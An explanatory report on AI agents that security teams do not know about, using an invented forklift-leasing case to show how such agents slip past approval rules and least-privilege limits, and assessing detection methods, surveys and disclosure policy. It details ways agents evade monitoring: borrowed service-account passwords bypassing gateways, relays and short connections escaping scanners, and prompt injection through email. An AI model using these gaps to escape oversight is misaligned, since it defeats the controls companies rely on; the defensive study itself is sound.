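# AI agents unknown to security teams: effects on human approval and least-privilege access

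## What an unknown agent is, and how approval and access are decided

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and tools carry them out, such as reading a mailbox, changing a database record or running a command. An unknown agent is one in use in an organisation whose security team does not know that it exists, or does not know that it is an agent. Security teams are often unaware of agents because employees install them, suppliers add them to products the company already uses, or developers build them into existing services. Companies limit what agents do mainly in two ways. Human approval holds certain actions until a named person agrees to them, and least privilege gives each user or program only the permissions its task needs. Both work best when the security team knows that the agent is there.

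An invented case will help define the terms. Joan Petrie manages accounts at a company that leases forklifts. She is responsible for 60 of its 18,000 customers and spends most of each Monday answering their emails about renewals. One evening she installs an agent on her work laptop to read the renewal emails, look up each contract in the customer database, draft replies for her to check and, once a customer has agreed, enter the new renewal date. She gives it access to her email by clicking "accept" on a page that lists reading, sending and deleting messages. Her own database account requires a code from her phone at every sign-in, so she instead gives the agent a password that a colleague in sales operations gave her last year for loading figures into a spreadsheet. She tells nobody about the agent, mostly because it doesn't occur to her that she should.

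### What makes the program an agent

The company already runs many automated programs, including one that copies lease data between the customer database and the billing system every night. A programmer wrote each of its steps, so anyone who reads the code knows what it will do. In Joan's program, a language model chooses the steps as it runs. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how to find agents on company computers, counts software as an agent when it meets three conditions: it reaches a language model, remotely or on the same machine; it runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions; and it has tools that act on its surroundings, such as a command line, the file system or a browser. Joan's program gives the model her instruction and Monday's emails, and the model responds with a request to look up a contract. The program runs the lookup and returns the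 result, the model makes its next request, and so on until the replies are in her drafts folder.

A script of a few dozen lines can meet all three conditions, so an agent doesn't need a product name or an installer. No one, including Joan, can write down beforehand the exact actions it will take. Official descriptions emphasize this second point. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes systems that can decide and act with limited human supervision. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by six cyber security agencies from five countries, adds that agents pursue objectives their users have only partly specified.

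A program that sends each incoming email to a model and files the summary does not count as an agent, because it has no loop and the model does not choose which tools to use. If a developer lets the model decide whether to forward the email, look something up first or do nothing, the program becomes an agent. This change may take only a few lines of code.

### Degrees of being unknown

Security staff have long used the term shadow IT for hardware and software that employees use without the IT department's formal approval. Unapproved agents are not the same as unknown ones, because a security team may know about an agent it never approved, or may have approved an application without knowing that it contains an agent. To write rules for an agent and review its access, the team needs to know about it, whether or not it was approved. That knowledge belongs in an agent register, which lists each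 of the organisation's agents with its owner, purpose and permissions.

Joan's agent is not on any list. The mail service has a record of her click and the database logs the agent's sign-ins, but nobody has connected these records with an agent, and doing so takes separate work.

In other cases the organisation has listed the application but not its agent feature. Suppose the maker of the customer database ships an update with an assistant that merges duplicate records on request. The company reviewed and listed the database years ago, and the entry is still correct but does not cover the assistant. A personal blog post, tianpan.co's *Shadow Agents* (2026), describes an in-house version of the problem, in which an agent inside an approved internal service makes calls that look like the service's ordinary traffic. Code reviewers, who are trained to spot bugs, miss the three added lines that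 crossed the boundary. The post is a practitioner's argument without measurements, but the mechanism is plausible and explains why a complete list of applications cannot replace a register of agents.

An agent can also be listed in the register with its owner or some of its connections missing. In an article for The Hacker News, the security vendor Wing Security describes agents that teams share, that collect integrations over the years and that often have no clear owner. Wing sells products for this problem, so its "often" deserves some caution. Strictly speaking, such an agent is known and only its reach is unknown, but it belongs here because there is nobody to ask for approval if no owner is recorded, and an access review can't check connections missing from the register. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* similarly distinguishes a reasonable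 sense of what is running, which is enough for daily operations, from confidence that the organisation has identified and scoped every agent.

### How a system decides a request

When a request reaches the mail service or the database, the system identifies who is asking and then decides what that identity may do. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorisation as granting access to a principal. A principal is the entity that holds the permissions, and therefore the unit of accountability. In a company, principals are mostly accounts. A credential is a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity or of a right. Whoever presents a valid credential gets the permissions that go with it, and the basic check does not establish whether a person,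 a script or an agent presented it.

Saltzer and Schroeder also distinguished two designs, and Joan has used something close to each. In a list-oriented system, each protected object carries a list of the principals who may use it. The database works roughly this way, using the password to identify an account and then looking up that account's permissions. The account is a service account, made for software rather than a person. Sales operations set it up for the nightly billing program, which is why it can read and change every record. Joan has also used it to reach the data since last year, and her agent now uses it too, so log entries from the billing program, Joan and the agent all carry the same name.

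When Joan clicked "accept", she created an OAuth grant, which is permission that a user or administrator gives one application to act in another. The application holds this permission as a token, which works much like a ticket in a ticket-oriented system, where the principal holds an unforgeable ticket for each object it may use. After that single click, the token keeps working until it expires or somebody revokes it. The OAuth standard defines how systems generate, protect and deliver such tokens. Booth and colleagues note that OAuth is also the main way of authorising agents under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

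The mail connection is a case of delegation, in which the agent acts for a user under its own identity, so both identities are visible and both can limit the access. The service account is a case of impersonation, in which the agent acts under someone else's identity and the database receives only that one. Even in the mail service, though, the record shows a named application, and an administrator who reads it may not realise that a language model is choosing the actions. Booth and colleagues propose a project whose aims include finding ways for access systems to tell agents from humans. NIST has since published a summary of the comments it received and is still collecting more, according to *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of its cyber security centre, the NCCoE.

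### Least privilege, and what Joan's agent has beyond it

The same 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder states the principle that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage an accident or error can cause. It also makes misuse of a permission easier to investigate, because fewer programs hold that permission and need to be examined. An unknown agent makes the investigation harder, because if it can change customer records, it will be missing from the investigator's list of programs that can.

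Joan's case gives the following comparison, with invented figures and 30 fields to a customer record.

| System | Identity on the request | What that identity may do | What Joan meant the agent to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail | Joan, through an application she authorised | Read, send and delete anything in her mailbox | Read renewal mails and save drafts |
| Customer database | The service account | Read and change 30 fields in 18,000 records | Read 60 records and change one field in each |

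The difference between the last two columns is the agent's access beyond intent, meaning what it can do minus what its deployer meant it to do. The agent can change 540,000 fields in the database (18,000 × 30), which is 9,000 times the 60 Joan intended, so the excess is 539,940 fields. Counting fields is crude, since a wrong bank account matters more than a wrong fax number, but it shows the size of the gap, and anyone can repeat the count before and after cutting the access.

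For the nightly billing program, "the job" in the principle is whatever the code does. An agent's job is harder to define, and Booth and colleagues list as an open question how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict the required actions at deployment. In a case like this one, it is still possible to define an upper limit on access. Joan cannot predict which contracts the agent will open next Monday, but she can say that none should belong to another account manager's customers. However, nobody who could enforce that limit has been told about it.

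A personal agent can act in ways its user never would. The article in The Hacker News reasonably objects that such an agent inherits its user's permissions, so it can do nothing the user could not already do. This is true of the mailbox, since Joan could always delete her own mail. But she would never have followed instructions that a stranger had hidden in a message. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents that monitor mail are open to this technique, called prompt injection, so anyone who can write to Joan has some chance of influencing what is sent under her name. The objection does not hold for the database, where her own account could change only her 60 customers' records, while the service account can change every customer's.

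### The parts of an approval trigger

Permissions set in advance what an identity may do, and an approval trigger adds a person's judgement at the moment of the action. Saltzer and Schroeder called this a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access and that leaves room for human judgement about whether access is needed. The modern version has four parts. Suppose that when an agent in the forklift company's register asks to change a customer record, the tool gateway holds the change until the agent's owner agrees.

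- The condition is that the request comes from a registered agent and would change a customer record.
- The held action is the change itself, which must not take effect while it waits.
- The person asked is the agent's owner, by name.
- The enforcement point, the place where the rule applies, is the tool gateway, a program that sits between agents and their tools and passes the calls along.

The Australian Signals Directorate advises that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. It recommends requiring approval for actions where an error would have serious consequences, including system resets, traffic leaving the network and the deletion of critical records.

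The fourth part, where the rule applies, gets less attention but limits the others, because a condition can use only the facts available there. A gateway has the agent's identity and the details of each call, but only for calls that pass through it. The sign-in service has a record of the account and the application at sign-in, but not of what happens afterwards. The system acted upon (here, the database) has the exact change and the account, but usually no indication of what kind of software sent the change. The agent's own program has the most information, including the model's stated reasons, but it is the weakest place for a rule because whoever runs the program can usually switch the rule off. Joan's agent came with a setting that asked her before each database change, and she turned it off on the second Monday.

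Her click on "accept" does not count as approval in this sense, because it gave the agent permission once for every message it might ever read, send or delete, without showing anyone a specific action to review.

### The effect on approval and the effect on access

An approval rule for agents can miss an agent that the company hasn't registered as one. When Joan's agent enters a renewal date, the company's rule doesn't apply, because the agent isn't in the register and its request doesn't go through the gateway. The database processes the request as one more change from the service account. There is no error, and that day's approval log looks the same as if no agent had touched a customer record, so an auditor who checks that every held action had an approver will find nothing wrong. The rule also misses the assistant inside the database product, because the company has listed that product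 as an application. An agent registered without an owner does trigger the rule, but nobody is assigned to approve the change, so it either waits indefinitely or goes through after a time limit, depending on the gateway's configuration. Rules that depend only on the action or the account can still catch some of these requests, and which ones they catch depends largely on the enforcement point.

An agent's permissions come from the account it uses, not from its purpose. The database checks each request against what the service account may do. Joan's instruction influences which actions the model chooses, but not which requests the database accepts, so if the model confuses two customers with similar names, the database will still accept the change to the wrong record. With the same instruction and Joan's own account, the agent could have changed records for 60 customers; with a database administrator's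 account, it could delete the customer table. Determining what an agent can do therefore requires finding out which accounts it uses, but it may also be able to cause things that those accounts' permissions don't cover. At Joan's company, the billing system issues an invoice whenever a renewal date changes. This is a connected workflow, a chain of automated steps across systems in which one step starts the next. The agent has no account or permissions in the billing system, yet by changing dates it can send an invoice to any of the 18,000 customers. Those invoices are part of its reachable access, meaning everything it can cause to happen, directly or through connected workflows.

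## Finding the agents nobody has registered

The forklift company has asked its security analyst, Ruth Colley, to find every agent missing from the register. She can search OAuth grants, sign-in logs, network traffic, cloud accounts, automation platforms, code repositories and employee computers, and ask the staff. Each of these sources misses some agents, and hardly any of the records contain the word "agent".

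### Where agents leave records

Ruth begins with the OAuth grants, because the mail service keeps them in one list for the whole company. It shows each application that an employee has connected, along with the employee's name and the application's permissions. An entry stays until somebody removes it, so on a Thursday she can still find an agent that runs only on Mondays. The list doesn't describe what the applications do, so she has to look up every unfamiliar name, and most turn out to be calendar tools or survey forms. Joan's agent is on the list, but its access to the database isn't, because Joan gave it a password for that.

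Sign-in logs cover part of that gap. The billing program signs in to the database from a server at two in the morning, so when its service account signs in from a sales laptop at 9.15 on a Monday, something else is using it. Ruth can't tell from the log whether that is an agent or Joan loading figures into her spreadsheet, since both would sign in from the same laptop. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals, most of whose organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a human's. Of those surveyed, 43% said their organisations used shared or generic service accounts for agents, and 31% said theirs let agents work under a person's identity; some did both.

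On the network, Ruth can see that a laptop connected to a company that sells access to language models. She can't see which program opened the connection, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same. Canale and Soulis list other blind spots. Laptops spend much of their time outside the office network, and a model that runs on the laptop sends nothing out. An agent can also use a relay, a service that forwards requests to a model provider under its own web address. Switching to a relay takes a single setting for most agents. Researchers have had some success recognising agents from the size and timing of encrypted traffic, but that method needs a capture point on the network and a trained model, and it produces a probability, not the name of a program or an employee.

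Some agents, such as GitHub's cloud coding agent, which runs on GitHub's own machines, never touch a company laptop. To find agents that run in the company's cloud accounts, Ruth can look for charges from a model service and for programs that hold keys to one. She won't see accounts that a developer opened separately. *Shadow IT*, 2023 guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), includes such unmanaged accounts among the usual forms of unknown asset.

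Automation platforms, where staff link applications into workflows, are worth searching early. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* describes a second Cloud Security Alliance survey, of 418 IT and security professionals. They had most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%), followed by language-model platforms with custom tools and plugins (47%), online software with built-in automation (40%) and workflows that developers had built (40%). A search of laptops alone would probably miss many of these. Ruth can filter an automation platform for workflows that include a model, but she still has to open each one to see whether the model chooses the steps.

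She can search code repositories for libraries that call a model and for configuration files that connect an agent to its tools. A match doesn't prove that the code is running. The search also misses scripts that their authors never uploaded, and Joan has never used a repository.

Asking staff is the only method that also reveals what an agent is for. But if Ruth asks "Do you use any AI agents?", Joan may well answer no, because she thinks of hers as a mail tool. Ruth would get a better answer by asking "Does anything read your mail or change customer records for you?" Some people will also keep quiet deliberately. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,000 people, which Canale and Soulis cite, 61% had avoided revealing when they used AI and 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies.

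### What an agent leaves on a computer

For employee computers there is a more exact account of what a search can find. Canale and Soulis wrote an open-source program for Windows, Agent Detector, and tested it on agents they had built themselves. They sort the evidence that an agent leaves into six layers:

- software identity, such as the program's name, location and verified publisher;
- runtime structure, meaning the command that started the program and the other programs it starts;
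- network connections and the service at the other end;
- installation records, including extensions and packages;
- configuration, such as settings folders, lists of tools and the address of a model;
- history, meaning the traces Windows keeps of programs that ran earlier.

They also divide agents and their supporting software into nine classes. The table lists the layers where each class is usually easiest to see.

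| Class | Example | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code | All layers except installation |
| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | All layers except runtime |
| Code editors built around AI | Cursor | All layers except runtime |
| Agents added to a code editor | GitHub Copilot | Network, installation, configuration |
| Programs that run models locally | Ollama | All six layers |
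| Agentic browsers and extensions | Perplexity Comet | Identity, installation, history |
| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI | Network, installation |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop | Runtime, network |
| Supporting infrastructure | Tool servers, relays | Runtime, configuration |

The classes overlap, since a coding agent can run inside an editor and start its own tool servers. Software further down the list looks less like a product. An ordinary software inventory relies on identity and installation records, so it finds Claude Desktop easily but has no such records to match for a home-made script. On the test computer, Claude Code left evidence in all six layers. A home-made Python agent left a connection to a model provider and a command shell it had started. The other layers contained at most a record that Python had run.

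### Why behaviour alone cannot identify an agent

Security software often catches unfamiliar malware by what it does. An agent's behaviour seems distinctive too, because it keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands between messages. Canale and Soulis argue that this isn't enough. They describe a running program p by two sets of features:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

Here β(p) is the behaviour of p, meaning which programs it starts and the number and timing of its connections. ι(p) is its identity, meaning the names of the software and of the services it contacts. For example, one script asks a model what to do every few seconds and runs a command after each reply. A second script is identical except that it contacts a public index of software packages instead of the model. The paper calls these scripts behavioural twins. They have the same β, so any detector that uses only β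 must give the same answer for both, and will either miss the agent or raise a false alarm about its twin.

Programs that behave exactly like an agent are rare outside a laboratory, but programs that behave much like one are common on developers' computers. A package installer, for example, also downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs commands. The argument does not rule out better behavioural detectors. A model sends its answer in a stream of small pieces, and an agent tends to act just after the stream ends, so a detector that measured this timing might distinguish an agent from a package installer. The paper includes no test of such a detector.

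Identity alone has the opposite weakness, because a chat program and an agent may contact the same model service. Agent Detector therefore combines the two, reporting a probable agent when a program contacts a known model service and has started a command shell or a similar tool. It recognises some services by internet addresses that the provider publishes and only that service uses. Other services share addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector looks for their names in the DNS cache, where Windows briefly stores the website names it has recently looked up.

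### The test and its results

Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents, 3 AI components that are not agents (a model library, a tool server and a client without tools) and 9 harmless workloads on one laptop, and repeated the whole set five times. Most of the agents contacted a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key, which the service rejected, and then sent a harmless command to a shell. Three of the harmless workloads behaved exactly like agents. Five were ordinary developer tasks such as installing packages, and one was a loop of commands that had inherited a setting normally used by AI tools.

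For comparison, they ran three simpler detectors on the same programs. The first looked for the file names of known AI products. The second flagged any script interpreter, such as Python, that had an encrypted web connection and had started a shell. The third flagged any program that had done both. The figures below count a detection if it occurred in most of the five runs, with the rights of an ordinary user.

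| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | AI components flagged (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known product names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, interpreters only | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 3 |

The result for product names was zero because the authors wrote the agents themselves. As predicted, both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a package installation. They also missed an agent that used a local model and one that worked through a browser instead of a shell.

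Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because its authors changed its rules after seeing it fail on these same programs, which were therefore no longer an independent test. An early version raised a false alarm about the inherited setting, and a later one missed every agent whose provider shares its addresses. Two of the 12 agents turned up in only three of five runs, and every scan took place within seconds of the agent's start, when the evidence is freshest. With administrator rights, the score was 11 of 12. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of agents found overlap: 74% to 100% for Agent Detector and 43% to 95% for the interpreter rule. The test does show what kind of agent each method misses, which is more useful to Ruth than a ranking.

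### What a scan of the computer misses

Agent Detector normally scans once an hour, and several of its misses come from timing. An agent that ran for five seconds and stopped before the scan left only a record that Python had run. If such an agent runs once a day at a random time, an hourly scan has about a 1 in 720 chance of catching it each day (5 seconds out of 3,600).

Canale and Soulis also tested an agent that contacted its model every ten seconds and closed the connection after five. The detector reported it in 15 of 40 scans (38%) run at random intervals. If Joan's agent behaved like this for three hours every Monday and the scans were independent, Ruth would have about a 76% chance of detecting it at least once in a morning (1 − 0.625³). Independence is a generous assumption, since in the main test, where the scans and the agent's calls both ran on regular schedules, the detector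 found the same agent in three of five runs in one configuration and in none of five in the other.

The cached name records that link connections to providers also expire. In the paper's test, agents stayed connected for six minutes to four providers that use shared addresses. After 295 seconds, the detector could no longer link any connection to its provider, and it always lost the link to OpenAI in less than a minute. An hourly scan will therefore usually miss an agent that opens one connection and keeps it open.

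The detector missed two other agents. One ran in a Linux environment inside Windows, which does not list that environment's programs or connections. The other used a relay whose address was not in the detector's catalogue. The detector might also miss Joan's agent, which reads mail and queries the database from within its own program. Because it never starts a shell, the rule for probable agents doesn't apply. If her provider has its own address range, a scan can report the connection with medium confidence while it is open. If the provider shares its addresses, the finding gets low confidence and triggers no warning. A well-known product would still leave its installation record. Logging every program start, connection and name lookup as it happens would catch more short-lived agents but produce far more data. The authors did not test this.

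Product lists also go out of date quickly. OpenClaw, a personal agent, appeared after Canale and Soulis had designed their catalogue, and until somebody adds an entry for it, only the general rules can detect it. In a January 2026 blog post that they quote, Cisco warned that agents of this kind can run commands, read and write files, and leak data past the controls companies use to prevent leaks. Microsoft now lists OpenClaw among the local agents it detects. These two security vendors' accounts describe what the program can do and whether a scanner recognises it, but they don't show how many companies found it on their computers in early 2026 or what those companies did next.

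### Estimating how many are still missing

After a month, Ruth has found 60 agents through OAuth grants and 40 on computers. Fifteen are on both lists, so she has found 85 different agents (60 + 40 − 15). She can use the overlap to estimate how many she has missed with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals.

Of the 40 agents she found on computers, 15 also had an OAuth grant on her list, which is 37.5%. If the OAuth search catches 37.5% of all agents, the 60 it found are 37.5% of the total, and the total is 160:

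60 × 40 / 15 = 160

About 75 agents would then still be unknown. This figure is rough because the overlap is small. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 105 to 205 for the total number of agents.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an agent neither more nor less likely to be on the other. In practice the lists are probably related. A popular product is easy to recognise both among OAuth applications and on a laptop, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose the company had 240 agents. Independent searches would have about 10 agents in common (60 × 40 / 240), but if popular products raise the overlap to 15, Ruth calculates 160, which is 80 too few. Agents that run in a provider's cloud can have the opposite effect, because they may have OAuth grants but never appear on a computer, which reduces the overlap and makes the estimate too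 high.

Matching the lists is another source of error. Joan's agent might appear in the mail service under the developer's company name and on her laptop as a Python program. If Ruth fails to match 5 of the 15 pairs, her overlap falls to 10 and her estimate rises to 240, even though the number of agents hasn't changed.

Some agents can't appear on either list, such as one that runs on a cloud server and signs in with a service account's key. The estimate of 160 doesn't include them, so Ruth can use it to decide whether to keep searching these two sources, but not to report that the company has 160 agents.

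### How common unknown agents are

No survey counts the unknown agents in each company. The nearest figures for 2026 come from the second Cloud Security Alliance survey, two surveys by software companies, and monitoring data that Reco (2026) published in a press release. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* and ITWeb's *As agentic AI adoption accelerates, Rubrik warns of growing security gaps* report the software companies' surveys.

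| Reported by | Sample | Sponsor | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Paypers | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security | Enterprises with unknown agents | 82% |
| IDM | 750 enterprise leaders | AvePoint, with Osterman Research | Organisations unable to account for unsanctioned agent activity | 21.1% |
| ITWeb | More than 1,600 IT and security leaders | Rubrik | Respondents reporting full visibility of their agents | 23% |
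| Reco | Data from its own platform | Reco | AI tools without IT oversight | 80% |

The 82% and the 21.1% measure different things, so both can be true. The Paypers' headline refers to enterprises that have unknown agents, but the article describes respondents who had discovered previously unknown agents, 41% of them more than once. A company that discovered an agent in spring and registered it in summer would count as having discovered one, and could still truthfully say in autumn that it can account for its agents. A company that has never searched has no discoveries to report, however many agents it has.

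Respondents' confidence is a poor guide. In the 418-person survey, 68% trusted their ability to monitor agents, but the same group reported finding agents they hadn't known about. Rubrik's researchers think their own 23% figure is probably too high. All four sponsors sell security or data governance software and benefit from alarming figures. Reco's 80% figure covers AI tools of every kind, not just agents, and its customers may differ from other firms.

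Microsoft's *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% of UK employees have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. This figure is often quoted in Britain, but it is even less relevant to unregistered agents, because the tools are mostly assistants for tasks such as drafting messages and few would meet the definition of an agent.

The surveys make it likely that a company using agents has had at least one that its security team didn't know about, but they don't help Ruth judge whether she has 10 or 100 left to find. The closest thing to a measurement of the share that security teams know about comes from the security vendor Snyk, cited by Canale and Soulis. Among users of Snyk's discovery product, security teams could see roughly a third of the organisation's AI. That figure covers AI of all kinds and again comes from a vendor's own customers.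 Ruth's 85 out of an estimated 160 would be 53%.

### Why one search is not enough

Agents also create things that nobody has approved, including scripts, scheduled automations and tool servers, and some of these are agents themselves. Canale and Soulis built a simple model of how this stock of artifacts grows:

Xₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ) Xₜ + ρAₜ

X is the number of unapproved artifacts, and A is the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. Each of those employees creates ρ artifacts a month, and a share δ of all unapproved artifacts is retired or abandoned each month. A share φ of the artifacts is agentic, and each agentic artifact creates σ new ones a month, so the reproduction rate is σφ. If one artifact in five is agentic and each of those creates one more every two months, the reproduction rate is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

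Now suppose each agent user creates 0.5 artifacts a month, so that reproduction adds 10% to the stock each month. If the company retires 5% a month, the stock grows exponentially by 5% a month, doubling about every 14 months, even before counting what employees create. If the company retires 15%, the stock shrinks by 5% a month before employees' additions and settles at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10) = 10 artifacts per employee. At that level, the company retires 1.5 artifacts per employee each month, while existing artifacts create 1.0 and the employee creates 0.5.

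The next table shows both cases starting from zero. To keep the arithmetic simple, every employee in the table uses an agent from the first month, whereas adoption rises gradually in the paper.

| Artifacts per employee after | Retiring 5% a month | Retiring 15% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 24 months | 22.3 | 7.1 |
| 36 months | 47.9 | 8.4 |
| Long run | No limit | 10 |

Canale and Soulis chose all of these values to show how the model behaves and don't claim that any real company is in the exponential case. They know of no measurement of σ, and the model leaves out limits that a real company would reach, such as employees' attention and computing budgets. The equation produces exponential growth whenever reproduction exceeds retirement, so the model is not evidence that such growth is happening.

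The formula separates the factors a company can change. Searching matters because staff can't deliberately retire an artifact that nobody has found. But with the same values, a company would have to retire 60% of its artifacts every month to get down to one per employee (0.5 / (0.60 − 0.10) = 1), which hardly seems achievable. Offering approved alternatives reduces the number of people using unapproved agents, and restricting what agents may install reduces how many artifacts they create. A single search goes out of date, so how often Ruth repeats it should depend on how quickly new agents appear.

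### Bans and no-blame disclosure

The company's managers could ban unapproved agents or promise not to punish anyone who reports one. In a blog post of 7 September 2026, the NCSC advised organisations to reduce the use of unapproved AI but not to expect to eliminate it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*, David Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, said that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools". He recommended discussing openly which tools staff want and setting clear limits on safe use. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* called the advice a crackdown, which is only partly accurate. The NCSC wants tighter policies, but it also attributes much of the problem to policies that don't meet business needs and so push employees towards unapproved tools.

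In its older guidance, the NCSC argues that if a company blames someone for using an unapproved system, colleagues become reluctant to mention their own, and the company can see even less than before. It recommends a quick, simple way to request new tools and a process for bringing unapproved ones under control. Canale and Soulis apply similar reasoning in their detector, which notifies users instead of blocking agents. They worry that blocking would move agents to personal devices, where the company couldn't see them at all. The notice lists the agents found, links to the company's policy, and returns after every scan until the agent is gone.

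The case for a ban is strongest when the danger is immediate. The NCSC warns that an attacker who exploits a flaw in an agent gains the same data and privileges as the agent, so a company that finds a dangerous agent can't leave it running. A ban also gives employees a clear rule, and many will follow it, but enforcement is harder. A company can stop a named product from running, but stopping home-made Python agents the same way would mean blocking Python, which some of its developers need for their work.

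The evidence for disclosure is weaker than the confident advice suggests. The NCSC's argument rests on reasoning and professional judgement, and its guidance cites no comparison between companies that punished staff and companies that didn't. The survey in which 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI confirms that people hide it, but they may have done so from embarrassment or habit rather than fear of punishment. Supporters of a ban have no better data. Bello and Hastings, in a model of AI use at work that Canale and Soulis cite, found that prohibition left risk close to its level under baseline measures, but that result depends on the values they put into the model.

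Joan's case favours disclosure because the most dangerous part of the arrangement is the borrowed service account password, which only she and the colleague who gave it to her can readily explain. The OAuth list would lead Ruth to the mail connection, and a scan might find the program on the laptop. But if the company disciplines people for sharing passwords, Joan and her colleague will probably both stay silent. A reasonable policy would promise not to punish people for agents they report by a certain date, while allowing the company to cut off risky access at once. The promise has to cover the password as well as the agent.

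The law can also require openness. French employers, for example, must tell staff about any monitoring device before it collects information about them, and companies with at least fifty employees must first consult the works council. A secret search of laptops may therefore be unlawful in France, even if it would find more agents.

Disclosure also gives Ruth another list to compare with the other two. Suppose 30 people each report an agent, and 12 of those agents are already among her 85. Her searches would then have found 40% of the reported agents, which implies a total of about 212 (85 / 0.4), above the earlier estimate of 160. The people who come forward are not a random sample. If they mostly use well-known products that her searches find easily, even 212 is too low.

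## Checking which approval rules an unknown agent would meet

Ruth has found 85 agents and estimates that about 75 more are still missing. Rules that begin "when a registered agent asks to" don't cover the missing agents, but the company's older rules apply to whoever makes the request. One of these requires a second signature on every payment above £5,000. Her managers overlook the older rules when they assume that nobody can write a rule that covers an agent missing from the list. To find out which approvals an unknown agent would meet, Ruth has to go through the places where the company enforces its rules and check what each rule depends on.

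### The agent's own program

Many agents ask their user before they act. Amazon's cloud-computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), told The Stack that its coding agent Kiro by default requests authorisation before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it can take. A rule like this comes with the program, so it applies even to an agent that is not on a register. A rule of this kind was the only approval rule that ever applied to Joan's agent, and when she turned it off, Ruth could not find out.

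AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives another reason not to depend on rules at this level. Telling a model to ask for approval first can fail because the model may make a mistake or fall for a prompt injection. Checks in the agent's code are more reliable, but a company with many agents will struggle to audit them all, and it won't plan to audit the code of an agent it doesn't know about.

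### The tool gateway

AWS sells a gateway like the one the forklift company uses. Its rules have been generally available since 3 March 2026, and security staff can set them without touching the agent's code, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Once a company attaches a set of rules, the gateway blocks every call that no rule allows. One of AWS's sample rules allows a bulk discount only for a top-tier customer who orders at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed token, which the model can't alter. The quantity comes from the model's request, so the gateway checks it against the 50-item minimum. The list of tools that the gateway sends to the agent also omits any that are always forbidden.

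Such a gateway blocks by default, so it doesn't strictly need to recognise each agent. A new agent connected to it could do nothing until a rule allowed it. Joan's agent, however, signs in to the database directly, so its calls never reach the gateway. AWS's software can check mathematically whether a set of rules allows too much, but that check doesn't cover calls that bypass the gateway.

The company could change the database so that it accepts changes only from the gateway. Joan's agent would then fail at its first update, but the rule that stopped it would be in the database, not the gateway. AWS also describes only two outcomes for a call, allow and deny, and treats human approval as a separate safety net. A company that wants a person to decide presumably has to add that step itself.

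### The sign-in service

A sign-in service can more easily catch an unknown agent, because an agent often needs a token from the service before it can reach anything. Conditional Access, the rule system in Microsoft's sign-in service, allows a token request, blocks it, or requires further proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Which rules apply depends on whose identity the token carries, and Microsoft's documentation distinguishes several patterns.

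| How the agent gets access | Identity the token goes to | Does a rule for agent identities apply? | Does a rule for all users apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a user | The user | No | Yes |
| Under its own identity | The agent | Yes | No |
| Through a user account made for the agent | That account | No | No |
| With a key that bypasses the sign-in service | None | No | No |

Joan's mail connection belongs in the first row. Even careful rules for agent identities would not affect it, but a rule that every user must enter a code before authorising an application would. Joan enters the code herself, so the rule confirms who she is and leaves her to decide whether to authorise the application. Her agent's access to the database belongs in the last row, because the database itself checks the service account's password.

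The third row needs its own rule because Microsoft's "all users" setting does not include accounts made for agents. An administrator has to create such an account, so someone in the company knows about it, though not necessarily the person who writes the rules. Some agents have no agent identity and appear in the directory as ordinary applications. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* says the same policies apply to these as to every other application, even when they are tagged as AI agents.

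### The workflow platform

On a workflow platform, an approval rule can depend on who starts a workflow or on a step inside it. GitHub, where many companies store and review code, has a rule based on who starts the workflow for Copilot, its own coding agent. When Copilot proposes a change, GitHub treats it as an outside contributor. The automated workflows that would normally test or publish the change wait until a person clicks a button, because these workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that lets administrators remove the wait, because it slows work down.

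This rule works only if GitHub recognises Copilot. If a developer at the forklift company runs a home-made agent under his own account, GitHub treats its changes as his and starts the workflows as usual. But if the workflow that publishes the company's website always stops for the web editor's approval, it stops whether the change came from the developer, Copilot or the home-made agent. The editor who set it up doesn't need to know about any of them.

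### The system acted upon

The payment rule works the same way. If a payment is over £5,000, the payment system waits for a second person to approve it. The rule depends only on the amount, so it applies whether or not an agent prepared the payment.

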